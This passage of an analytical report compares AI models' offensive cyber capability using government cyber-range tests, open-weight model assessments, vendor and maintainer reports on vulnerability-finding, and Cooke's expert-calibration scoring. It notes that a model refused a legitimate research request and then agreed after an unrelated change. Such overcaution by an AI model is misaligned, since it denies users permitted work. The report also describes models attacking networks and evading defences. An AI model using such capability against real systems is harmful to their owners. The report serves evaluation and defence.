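Most of these intervals are too wide to rank models that are close together, but a dozen runs are enough when the difference is extreme. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol had made only three attempts at Zero Energy and failed them all, compared with GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs. If the two models were equally good, there would be only a 1 in 455 chance that all three failures in the 15 runs were Sol's.

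Time and cost separate the two Astra models. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Medians from a dozen runs are uncertain, and the times varied, with the fastest run taking about a third of the median. But if both models' times vary by about that much, two equally fast models would rarely produce medians nearly three times apart.

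Both measures reflect more than skill. Time depends partly on server speed, and cost depends on OpenAI's prices. This matters less when both models come from the same company, but it would be a serious problem in a comparison with an Anthropic model.

More runs would narrow the intervals. Raising the lower end to 95% would take 72 successes in a row, which would cost about $12,000 at $168 a run. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running tests whose results are still uncertain and stops once they are precise enough. But if both Astra models succeed almost every time, extra runs will mostly confirm that Zero Energy is saturated for them, and a harder range would be more useful.

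### What Zero Energy leaves out

Zero Energy has automatic security controls but no security team monitoring the network and responding. An intruder who needs 15 hours on a real network has to avoid being removed for that long. This could matter for the ranking, because the Astra models may have improved less at hiding than at breaking in. In Irregular's separate tests of individual skills, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 52% of evasion tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 51%, compared with 100% and 85% on vulnerability research and exploitation. A range with active defenders might show a much smaller gap between these models than Zero Energy did.

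A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no login credentials, but AISI says they effectively started like an attacker who already has a foothold. The results are therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

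Other conditions, such as the lack of internet access, may have held the models back, and AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search through.

"Hardened" can describe different levels of defense, which makes the evaluations difficult to compare. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability if it can devise and carry out new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI says that Zero Energy supports OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold. But Irregular, which tested GPT-6 Astra in September, found that it could not successfully attack "fully hardened" targets. Both findings can be right, since a network can follow good practice and still be much less secure than the best-defended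 systems. For a ranking, it is safer to use what each model did on each test than to rely on the label.

The results rank both Astra models above Sol and, with less certainty, GPT-6.2 Astra above GPT-6 Astra. They can't be used to rank Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 because only OpenAI's models have been tested so far.

### Kimi K3 and the open-weight gap

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer can't withdraw it after release or monitor how people use it, and users can often remove its safeguards. Governments therefore want to know how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer.

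Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, AISI and CAISI published a joint preliminary assessment that found it well behind the best US models. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models averaged 28.5 steps. GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at offensive security, reached step 11.

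The step averages are more informative than the completion counts because they use what happened in every attempt, including the failures. One completion against six would be only borderline evidence of a difference, since equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. ExploitBench, which gives partial credit, also favors Kimi K3, which scored 32% to GLM-5.2's 24%. But Kimi K3 did not achieve full code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20.

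CAISI also combines test results into one score, using a method inspired by item response theory. A model that leads another by 400 points has ten times the odds of solving a task, so if the weaker model has a 50% chance, the stronger one has about 91%. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, cautions that Kimi K3's score is less certain than the others because it comes from ExploitBench alone. The way the model was hosted limited which tests the institutes could run.

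The evaluators tested the US models with safeguards off, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. This is the right comparison for ranking ability, but ordinary users get all of Kimi K3's ability and only part of the US models' ability. The gap in what the public can use is therefore smaller than the gap in these scores. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights.

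AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gives the broader estimate. AISI matched each open-weight model to the leading closed model with similar results and counted the months between their releases. On 70 stand-alone tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. This gives a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

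DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, fits the headline less well. It was about five months behind the frontier on the stand-alone tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't at the frontier even then. Its lag on long attacks was therefore probably more than seven months. AISI treats the range comparisons as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks a security skill or just has trouble with long tasks in general.

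The estimate may also be slightly unfair to open-weight models, because AISI did not tune its set-up to get the best out of them. A model that needs many tokens per step can also reach the token limit before it has tried everything it could. On the stand-alone tasks, at least, the limit probably doesn't explain the result, because each open-weight model still matched the same closed one when AISI repeated the comparison with 20 times as many tokens per task and a larger set of tasks.

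Price makes a bigger difference. A full-length attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus attempt, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek. The extra attempts help if the model sometimes succeeds, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

The same lag in months can also represent a much larger difference in ability when the leading closed models suddenly improve, because the lag measures how long ago those models were at the open-weight models' current level. AISI's estimate compares open-weight models with closed ones from before Mythos Preview, and AISI warns that it does not predict whether open-weight models will match the later jumps. The NCSC, however, expects open-weight models to reach capability comparable to the Astra models' during 2027, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (KBY Technologies,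 2026) reports. That forecast is reasonable, but it assumes that the lag will stay roughly the same.

### How much should official status count?

Government evaluations deserve extra weight for the access and independence they often have, and a university evaluation with both would deserve the same weight. Official status can't make up for a small sample, a planted attack route or the absence of a security team. One success in ten attempts, for example, is equally imprecise whether a government or a student runs the test.

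Another reason to trust AISI's results is that it discloses its mistakes. It reported the configuration error in Zero Energy even though doing so made its headline result less impressive. A developer evaluating its own model would have had less reason to look for such an error.

Governments also have interests, and a US agency has some stake in how a Chinese model compares with American ones. For Kimi K3, AISI's involvement and the use of a public benchmark reduce this worry. Anyone with enough computing power can now download the model and repeat the ExploitBench part of the assessment, though outsiders can't repeat the parts that use The Last Ones or Zero Energy.

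Analysts can also easily count one official finding several times. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) appeared on the same day as AISI's Zero Energy results and relies on them. Someone who entered the test, the NCSC's post and the news coverage as separate evidence for GPT-6.2 Astra would count the same 12 runs three times.

The NCSC adds its own judgment about real networks. It says the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of UK company networks. It also expects that defenders could usually detect such attacks. These opinions are useful because they come from people who know how companies defend themselves. But the NCSC puts no number on "perhaps likely" or on the proportion, so it would be hard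 to check later how well calibrated its judgment was.

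## How much can practitioners' reports tell us?

Security teams that try a model on their own software learn things that test scores don't show, such as how much of its output is wrong. But they rarely run two models under the same conditions, so their reports are hard to use in a ranking. The best-known reports are about Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), roughly 50 organisations had access to the model from April, and by June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

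### What early users found

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* is the most detailed account. Mythos Preview found 271 of the security bugs Mozilla fixed in version 150 of its Firefox browser. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means ordinary browsing could trigger the bug, not that anyone has a working attack. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to check, and an attacker usually has to chain several bugs to take over the browser.

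Before Mozilla published these ratings, SecurityWeek inferred that many of the bugs were probably minor, because the official advisory credited only three CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) to Claude. But Mozilla groups bugs it finds itself under shared CVEs, and three other CVEs in the same release covered 316 such bugs. So CVE counts can be a very poor measure of how much a model found.

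Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) covers more than fifty of the company's own code repositories. Cloudflare ran other leading models in the same harness as Mythos Preview. The other models found a fair number of the same bugs but tended to stop before combining them into a complete attack, which Mythos Preview could do. This fits the test results, which show a clearer lead for Mythos Preview in exploit development than in discovery. However, Cloudflare gives no counts, and it used Mythos Preview to adapt the harness to that model's strengths, which may have put the others at a disadvantage.

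The security company Palo Alto Networks tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In April, its *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that the models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. In the guide's May update, the company announced 26 CVEs covering 75 issues. It normally announces fewer than five CVEs a month. The models wrote working exploits more than 70% of the time in internal testing, according to Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026).

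AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tried Mythos Preview on important code that AI tools already review continuously. AWS described the model as "more productive than previous models" at finding security problems, which could mean it found slightly more or ten times as many.

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, was much less impressed. Curl is a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, a 2026 post on daniel.haxx.se, he describes a scan that someone else with access to Mythos Preview ran for the project in May. The model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false positives and the other was an ordinary bug. Stenberg saw no evidence that the model was much better at finding flaws than earlier tools, and he concluded that the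 hype was mostly marketing.

Epoch AI suggests that earlier AI tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found. That may partly explain the modest result, but curl still had other flaws. A few weeks after the scan, the project had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, only one of them from the Mythos scan. People may have reported some of the others before the scan. Stenberg doesn't say how long the scan ran or how the person running it set it up, so the result could be due to the set-up as much as the model.

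Reports from the autumn are even harder to tie to a particular model. In September, an Anthropic researcher using the company's new OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source software, found one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time, which Stenberg's team rated high severity. In November, the service sent curl another 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs and one as completely wrong. As far as Stenberg knows, Anthropic doesn't say which model the scanner uses, so these results can't help rank a particular version of Mythos.

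In another autumn report, Athena, a tool from the security company Chainguard, confirmed over a dozen flaws in one open-source project during a six-hour Mythos run (The Hacker News, *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full*, 2026). Most of the flaws let an attacker run code without logging in. The running time is useful, but ranking Mythos on this result would require giving a rival six hours on the same project.

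### What users notice that tests miss

Most security tests count successes and ignore false alarms, which take a lot of work to check in practice. Suppose two models each find 70 real flaws, but one produces 100 reports and the other 700. The second model's users have to check seven times as many reports to find the same number of real flaws. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* quotes Cisco, the networking company, as warning that leading models are wrong often enough to make their unreviewed output "worthless".

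Palo Alto Networks had a false-positive rate of about 30%, but such rates depend on what counts as a false positive. In curl's November batch, 40 of the 45 claims (89%) were not vulnerabilities, but only 4 (9%) failed to identify a real problem. Curl had also become stricter about what it accepts as a low-severity vulnerability, so even its May and November figures aren't directly comparable.

Users also see how long triage takes, which is the work of sorting real problems from the rest. Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview's reports made fewer vague claims and gave clearer steps for reproducing a flaw, so engineers could decide more quickly whether to fix it. At curl, the main problem by then was the number of real issues. Its maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that they could rest, and Stenberg complains that AI-written reports now run to hundreds of lines. Over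 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort.

Triage affects attackers less than defenders, because an attacker can stop after finding one flaw that works, while a defender has to deal with every serious one. A model that tests its own findings is useful to both, but a ranking for defenders should penalise false alarms more heavily than a ranking of offensive capability.

Some reports also show how models behave against hardened software. Mozilla's logs contained many attempts to escape Firefox's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, by a route that human researchers had used before. The attempts failed because an earlier redesign had closed that route. A count of the bugs found would omit these failures, although they show which defences still work.

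A score can also hide how much guidance a model needs. When Cloudflare asked a model to find vulnerabilities in a whole repository, the model's search lacked focus. A single session on a 100,000-line repository usefully covered perhaps 0.1% of what an attacker might target before the model ran out of working memory. Cloudflare got better results by running about fifty agents at once, each looking for one type of flaw in one area, and having a separate agent try to disprove their findings.

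Mythos Preview may need less expert guidance than older models. An experienced vulnerability researcher with early access said it could find more "with a weaker prompt", according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). If so, its lead over them could be large for a beginner and much smaller for a team that has already built a good harness. A test that gives every model expert-written instructions would miss that difference.

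Refusals can also affect users' impressions of a model. Cloudflare's version of Mythos Preview lacked the extra safeguards of publicly available models but still refused some legitimate requests. In one case it refused to research a project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment. Someone who gave up after the first refusal would have rated the model lower than someone who tried again.

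Practitioners don't always agree about a model's strengths. Cloudflare praised Mythos Preview for proving that flaws were exploitable. In a blog post quoted by Axios, XBOW called it extremely powerful for auditing source code but less powerful at validating exploits. They possibly disagree because Cloudflare could compile and run its own code, while penetration testers often have only a running website to attack. Averaging the two opinions would hide a difference that matters to users.

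### More flaws, or more searching?

The most striking evidence from the field is the rise in published vulnerabilities. Epoch AI counted high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 notable organisations and found that the total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, but it isn't necessarily a measure of how much better the model was.

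But the amount of searching rose at the same time. Project Glasswing's credits were worth up to $100 million, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme added to the total. The figures don't show how much of that money went into finding these flaws. Suppose a team spends $10,000 on an old model and finds 20 flaws, then spends $100,000 on a new one and finds 72. The count has risen 3.6-fold, but the cost per flaw has also risen, from $500 to about $1,400. That doesn't mean the new model is worse, because the first search may have removed the easy flaws. To compare the models fairly, the team would have to run both on the same version of the code with the same budget.

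Mozilla's figures show how the causes can combine. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. The increase therefore began before Firefox 150 shipped the 271 fixes from Mythos Preview. Even in April, other models in the same pipeline found roughly 37 of the bugs. Mythos Preview found about seven times as many, but that ratio doesn't measure how much better it is, because Mozilla doesn't report how long it ran each model.

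An earlier comparison has the same problem. Mozilla's first announcement, quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, says Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in an earlier Firefox release. Mozilla attributes the twelvefold rise from 22 to 271 to both better models and the harness it built in the meantime. It says Opus 4.6 also found an impressive number of new flaws when run in the new harness, but doesn't say how many.

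According to Epoch AI, the startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. This weakens the argument that only a model like Mythos Preview could have found them. But recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it among millions of lines. A model that flags all code as dangerous would also flag every real flaw, so the result would be more informative with the small models' false-alarm rate on safe code. AISLE also makes a scanner, one of those that curl had used before Mythos Preview, so it benefits if people believe that the choice of model matters less.

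### Other ways reports can mislead

A model can look more or less capable depending on which tools were used before it. Palo Alto Networks' 75 issues came from its first full scan of more than 130 products with these models, so they probably included flaws that had built up over years. At curl, Mythos Preview was used after AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security, which had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months. Mythos Preview might have found many more bugs at curl if it had been used first, and the Palo Alto Networks scan might have found far fewer if similar tools had already been used there.

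Anthropic also chose who got early access. Many partners had staff and infrastructure that most users lack, and Palo Alto Networks put hundreds of its best security engineers on the work, so their results reflect expert use of the model. A partner that found nothing interesting also has little reason to publish, so the published reports may be more favorable than the typical experience.

Several of these companies have something to sell. AWS offers approved customers access to the model it praises (*Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026). Palo Alto Networks launched a paid service in the same April post that reported its findings. The blog flyingpenguin, in *Palo Alto Defenders Guide Refutes Mythos Claim*, checked the May figures and found 23 CVEs in the company's official feed instead of 26, with none rated critical and three rated high. The post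 is openly hostile, and the gap may only be a delay in publishing some entries, but the figures were worth checking. Sceptics can have interests too. Stenberg sells support for curl and admits to taking criticism of it personally, so he has reason to welcome a clean result.

Reports also repeat one another, sometimes inaccurately. Palo Alto Networks' own guides, two Axios articles and Epoch AI's review all describe that one company's experience. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview produced four false positives at curl, while Stenberg counted three false positives and one ordinary bug. The difference is small, but a reader could easily mistake the two accounts for separate tests.

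A controlled comparison avoids many of these problems. In *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* (2026), Zou, of Palo Alto Networks' research team, describes running several models on the same 14 projects. The most productive model found 235 confirmed flaws, 185 of which no other model found. The least productive found 139, including 93 that only it found. Zou doesn't name the models, so readers can't use the result to rank them.

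Zou concludes that defenders need several models, and Palo Alto Networks' *Putting OpenAI Cyber Models to Work for Defenders* (2026) uses the research to promote a service that combines them. The conclusion is reasonable, but the small overlap between the models' findings doesn't prove that they have different strengths. If the projects contain many hundreds of flaws and each run finds a random fraction, two runs of the same model would also produce mostly different lists. The research didn't include a second run of each model to test for this.

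### Turning an anecdote into evidence

The first step is to record who used which version of the model, on what code, at what cost and against what alternative. The main reports look like this:

| Report | Model | Target | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | An early version of Mythos Preview | Firefox | Other models in the same pipeline, with unknown effort |
| Cloudflare | Mythos Preview | Over 50 of its own repositories | Other models in the same harness, without counts |
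| Palo Alto Networks, May | Mythos, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber together | Over 130 of its own products | A normal month |
| Stenberg, May | Mythos Preview | 178,000 lines of curl | Earlier tools, on earlier code |
| Stenberg, November | Undisclosed | curl | Other vulnerability reports in 2026 |
| Zou | Several, unnamed | 14 open-source projects | One another |

None of these reports gives the cost. Mozilla's "early version" may also differ from the version other partners used, which matters because AISI's two checkpoints of Mythos Preview performed very differently.

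The next step is to ask how much likelier the report would be if model A were better than model B than if it were not. The ratio of the two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds the analyst gave before reading the report by this ratio gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × P(report if A is better) / P(report if A is not better).

Here is an example with invented numbers. "Better" means that A finds at least 50% more real flaws than B on the same budget. An analyst starts with odds of 1 (a 50% probability) that A is better. Then a partner with free credits publishes a post praising A. The analyst puts the chance of such a post at 60% if A is better and still at 40% if it isn't, because the partner has a new service to promote and has never tried B. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so the odds rise to 1.5 and the probability that A is better rises to 60%.

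Now suppose the partner had instead run both models on the same code with the same budget, and reviewers who didn't know which model had produced each report had confirmed twice as many flaws from A. The analyst might give this result a 50% chance if A is better and a 10% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 5, so the probability that A is better rises from 50% to 83%. Even if the number of flaws is the same in both cases, the partner's second report is stronger evidence because its result would be surprising if A were not better.

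By the same calculation, three independent posts like the first would multiply the odds by 1.5 three times, giving a probability of 77%, while three news stories about one post would leave it at 60%. Real reports usually fall between these cases because partners receive similar credits, incentives and early access.

Selection can make a post worthless as evidence. Whether each of 50 partners has a 40% or a 60% chance of praising the model, at least one will almost certainly praise it. Learning that at least one did therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The analyst would learn much more from knowing what proportion of all partners, including those who published nothing, praised it.

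By this standard, Cloudflare's report is fairly good evidence that Mythos Preview was better than its rivals at building complete attacks, because rival models in the same harness stopped before finishing them. It is weaker evidence about discovery, because the rival models found many of the same bugs. The May scan of curl counts somewhat against a large lead in discovery, but it would probably have found few bugs in such heavily checked code even if Mythos Preview was the best model available. The rise in CVEs barely helps with the ranking, because it was likely whichever model was better.

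The size of each likelihood ratio is still a judgment. Two analysts could read the same Cloudflare post and choose ratios of 2 and 8, which would raise a 50% probability to 67% and 89% respectively. Who supplies the ratios therefore matters, as does whether their estimates have been accurate on questions with known answers.

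## How is an expert's judgment scored?

Nobody observes a true likelihood ratio, so an analyst can't check directly whether an expert was right to choose 2 or 8. But the same expert can state probabilities for outcomes that the analyst can soon check. Weather forecasters worked out how to score such probabilities more than 70 years ago.

### Scoring a single probability

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to stop weather forecasters from "hedging", which meant forecasting something they didn't believe because it would score better. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is

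Brier score = 2 × (*f* − *o*)²,

where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The analyst averages this over all the forecasts, and lower is better. A forecaster who is certain and right scores 0, and one who is certain and wrong scores 2. (Many later authors leave out the 2, so their scores run from 0 to 1.)

In Brier's example, a forecaster makes ten forecasts of rain and gets an average score of 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions. Someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, so the forecaster had some ability to tell wet periods from dry ones.

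To see why hedging doesn't pay, suppose a security specialist believes there is a 70% chance that a model will complete a certain cyber range. If she states the probability *f*, the score she should expect is

2 × [0.7 × (1 − *f*)² + 0.3 × *f*²] = 2 × (*f* − 0.7)² + 0.42.

The first term on the right is zero only when *f* is 0.7. If she states her real belief, she expects a score of 0.42. If she hedges with 50%, she expects 0.50, and if she claims certainty, 0.60.

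Some sensible-looking rules don't work this way. If the analyst scored her on the distance between *f* and *o* without squaring it, her expected score would be 0.42 if she said 70% but only 0.30 if she said 100%, so she would do better by exaggerating.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if any other answer gives a worse expected score. The Brier score, which squares the distance between the forecast and the outcome, is strictly proper, but the unsquared distance isn't proper at all. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) set out the general theory in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. They also warn against comparing scores on different sets of questions, because some questions are easier to predict. Forecasters often correct for this by measuring improvement over a reference forecast, but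 the corrected score is generally no longer proper.

Many useful questions about AI hacking ability have a quantity as the answer, such as how many months one model is ahead of another. For these, the expert has to say which values are plausible and how plausible they are, rather than give a single probability.

### Cooke's classical model

The best-known way to score such answers is the classical model, which the Delft mathematician Roger Cooke developed and which is named for its similarity to classical hypothesis testing. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) gives the model's formulas and reviews 45 expert panels that used it, on subjects from nuclear accidents to volcanoes.

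Each expert answers every seed question with three numbers, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second (the median) and a 95% chance of being below the third. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the true value with probabilities *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05), respectively.

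Once the true values are known, the analyst counts how many fell in each interval and divides by the number of questions, *N*, to get the shares *s*. The analyst then calculates

statistic = 2*N* × sum of *s* ln(*s*/*p*),

adding up the four intervals and counting an empty one as zero. If the shares match *p* exactly, the statistic is zero, and it grows as they move apart.

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large by chance. The analyst finds it from the chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom (three because the four shares must add up to 1). A score near 1 means the answers fit the expert's stated probabilities well, and a score near 0 means chance is a very unlikely explanation for the misfit.

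Suppose Anna and Ben each answer ten seed questions:

| Where the true value fell | *p* | Anna's count | Anna's *s* ln(*s*/*p*) | Ben's count | Ben's *s* ln(*s*/*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.05 | 1 | 0.069 | 3 | 0.538 |
| Between 5% and 50% | 0.45 | 4 | −0.047 | 2 | −0.162 |
| Between 50% and 95% | 0.45 | 4 | −0.047 | 1 | −0.150 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.05 | 1 | 0.069 | 4 | 0.832 |
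| Sum | 1 | 10 | 0.044 | 10 | 1.057 |

Multiplying each sum by 2*N*, which is 20, gives a statistic of about 0.89 for Anna and 21.1 for Ben. Anna's calibration score is about 0.83 and Ben's is about 0.0001. Seven of the ten true values fell outside Ben's 90% ranges, when about one would be expected.

Low scores are common among real experts. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, looked at 322 experts from the earlier Delft studies and found that 73% scored below 0.05.

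The calibration score ignores how far off an answer was. A true value just above the 95% quantile counts the same as one a hundred times larger. This is because seed questions may be in dollars, hours or percentages, and there is no obvious way to add up errors in different units. But it can give the more accurate expert a lower score. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave the same ranges on ten questions, but one of them also got four medians exactly right. An exact hit counts as falling in the interval below the median, so that expert's counts were (1, 6, 2, 1) and the score was 0.39. The other expert's counts were (1, 4, 4, 1), which scored 0.83.

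The format also works badly for small counts. Suppose an expert's median is one success in ten attempts. The only lower count is zero, but a 5% quantile of zero would imply a 5% chance of fewer than zero successes. The earlier example question, about ten attempts on The Last Ones, has this problem. Asking for the average number of steps completed would suit the format better.

### Rewarding narrow ranges

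Two experts can be equally well calibrated when one gives much narrower ranges and is therefore more useful. The information score measures how concentrated an expert's answers are compared with a flat background, in which every value in some range is equally likely. For each question, it is

information = sum of *p* ln(*p*/*r*),

where *r* is the share of the background range that each interval covers. The range runs from the lowest to the highest of all the experts' quantiles and the true value, usually with an extra 10% at each end. For percentages, the analyst can simply use 0 to 100.

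If Anna answers a percentage question with 30, 50 and 70, her intervals cover 30%, 20%, 20% and 30% of the range, and her information score is 0.55. If Ben answers with 5, 15 and 25, his score is 1.22. Someone who answers 5, 50 and 95 scores 0, because those answers match the flat background. An expert's overall information score is the average over all the seed questions.

The true values hardly affect the information score because they can only widen the range used to calculate it, so an expert can score high just by giving very narrow intervals. That range also depends on the other experts' answers, so the score can't be used to compare people on different panels.

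### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is proportional to

calibration score × information score,

unless the calibration score is below a cut-off, in which case the weight is zero. The analyst then divides by the total so that the weights add up to 1.

Suppose Anna's and Ben's information scores average 0.55 and 1.22. Multiplying each average by the expert's calibration score gives 0.83 × 0.55, or about 0.46, for Anna and about 0.00012 for Ben. Without a cut-off, Anna gets 99.97% of the weight and Ben gets 0.03%. Any cut-off between their calibration scores gives Anna all the weight.

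Ben's narrow ranges could not have made up for his poor calibration. Anna's calibration score is more than 8,000 times Ben's, while the information scores of Hanea and Nane's 322 experts ranged from 0.25 to 3.81, a factor of about 15. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, which covers a World Health Organization study of foodborne disease, calls even a factor of 2 in information very noticeable.

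Calibration scores also vary much more than information scores in real panels. *A novel approach for evaluating contact patterns and risk mitigation strategies*, a study of COVID-19 in English primary schools, had teachers answer seven seed questions. Two teachers had calibration scores of 0.18, and another scored about 4 in a billion, which is what the formula gives when all seven true values fall in the same outer interval. Their information scores were 1.6, 2.2 and 2.6.

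Information matters more when experts' calibration scores are similar. Suppose a third expert, Cara, has counts of (1, 6, 2, 1), for a calibration score of 0.39, and her ranges are as narrow as Ben's, for an information score of 1.22. The product of her two scores is about 0.48. With Ben below the cut-off, Cara gets 51% of the weight and Anna gets 49%, although Anna's calibration score is twice as high.

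To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries different values. Each value produces a different set of weights and therefore a different combined answer to every seed question. The analyst scores each combination as if it were another expert and keeps the one with the highest product of calibration and information. In 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, that combination gave one expert all the weight. The other experts still had some influence, because their quantiles helped to set the background ranges.

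Cooke and Goossens rejected using a computer to search for the weights that give the best combined score, because those weights often didn't reflect how well each expert had done. In one study of Dutch office rents, combining two of the portfolio managers would have scored better than using the best one alone, but it would have excluded a third manager who was better calibrated than one of the two. Experts who see weights like that have less reason to trust the method or to answer honestly.

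Once the weights are set, the analyst combines the experts' distributions on the questions that matter. The combined probability of any outcome is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities. The analyst assumes that each expert's probability is spread evenly between quantiles.

Suppose Anna and Cara are asked what percentage of attempts a new model will complete on a new range. Anna answers 30, 50 and 70, and Cara answers 5, 15 and 25. Cara gives a 95% chance that the true value is below 25%, while Anna gives about 4%. The weighted average of these two probabilities is 51%, so the combined median is just under 25%.

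The combined 90% range runs from about 6% to 69%, wider than either expert's own range. The extra width is appropriate because the two experts have similar records but disagree, and the analyst doesn't know which is right. Averaging their quantiles instead would give a range of about 17% to 47%, which would hide the disagreement.

### Can an expert win by giving very wide ranges?

An expert usually can't earn a high score by giving very wide ranges. Suppose Dev answers every percentage question with 10, 50 and 90, and half the true values fall between 10 and 50 and the other half between 50 and 90. His counts are (0, 5, 5, 0). A calibrated expert should miss about one time in ten, so having no misses counts slightly against him, and his calibration score is 0.55. But his information score is only 0.037, so his product is 0.02, less than a twentieth of Anna's.

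This protection depends on who else is on the panel. If Dev's only competitor were Ben, Dev would get over 99% of the weight because Ben's calibration is so bad. The combined answer would accurately reflect how little the panel knows, but it wouldn't help anyone rank AI systems.

Dev could also cheat more cleverly by keeping his wide ranges on eight questions and deliberately giving absurd answers to the other two, such as 1, 2 and 3 for one and 97, 98 and 99 for the other. If the true values on those two are moderate, his counts become (1, 4, 4, 1), and his calibration score rises to 0.83. His average information score also rises, to about 0.70, because the absurd answers are extremely narrow. The product of the two scores would be 0.58, higher than Anna's.

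Cooke and Goossens say that the weights form an "asymptotically strictly proper" scoring rule, which seems to contradict this, but their guarantee applies to an expert's average probabilities over many questions, not to each answer separately. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, notes critics' objection that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule. Both sides have a point, but the long-run guarantee offers little assurance with only ten questions.

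In practice, Dev would have trouble getting away with it, because analysts using the classical model record the experts' reasoning and reviewers can see the individual answers. He would have to explain why he was almost certain that the answer was between 1% and 3%.

### Why ten questions are a weak test

Anna's 0.83 is the highest calibration score possible with ten questions. A perfect match would require half a true value in each outer interval, which is impossible, and at least 20 questions are needed to bring that requirement up to one whole value.

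A single answer can also change an expert's score and weight a lot. If one true value had fallen just below Anna's 5% quantile instead of just above it, her counts would have been (2, 3, 4, 1). Her score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31, and her weight against Cara from 49% to 26%. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into differences between scores above 0.05, but the weights depend on those differences.

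A short test also misses moderate overconfidence. In Anna's new counts, three of the ten true values fall outside her 90% ranges, three times the expected number, yet she scores a respectable 0.31. An expert with the same error rate would score 0.10 on 20 questions, with counts of (3, 7, 7, 3), and 0.006 on 40 questions, with counts of (6, 14, 14, 6).

Another weakness is that the chi-square distribution is only an approximation, and Hanea and Nane show that it fits poorly with ten questions. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten questions, but Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15. Even 15 may be too few to distinguish experts with similar calibration. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

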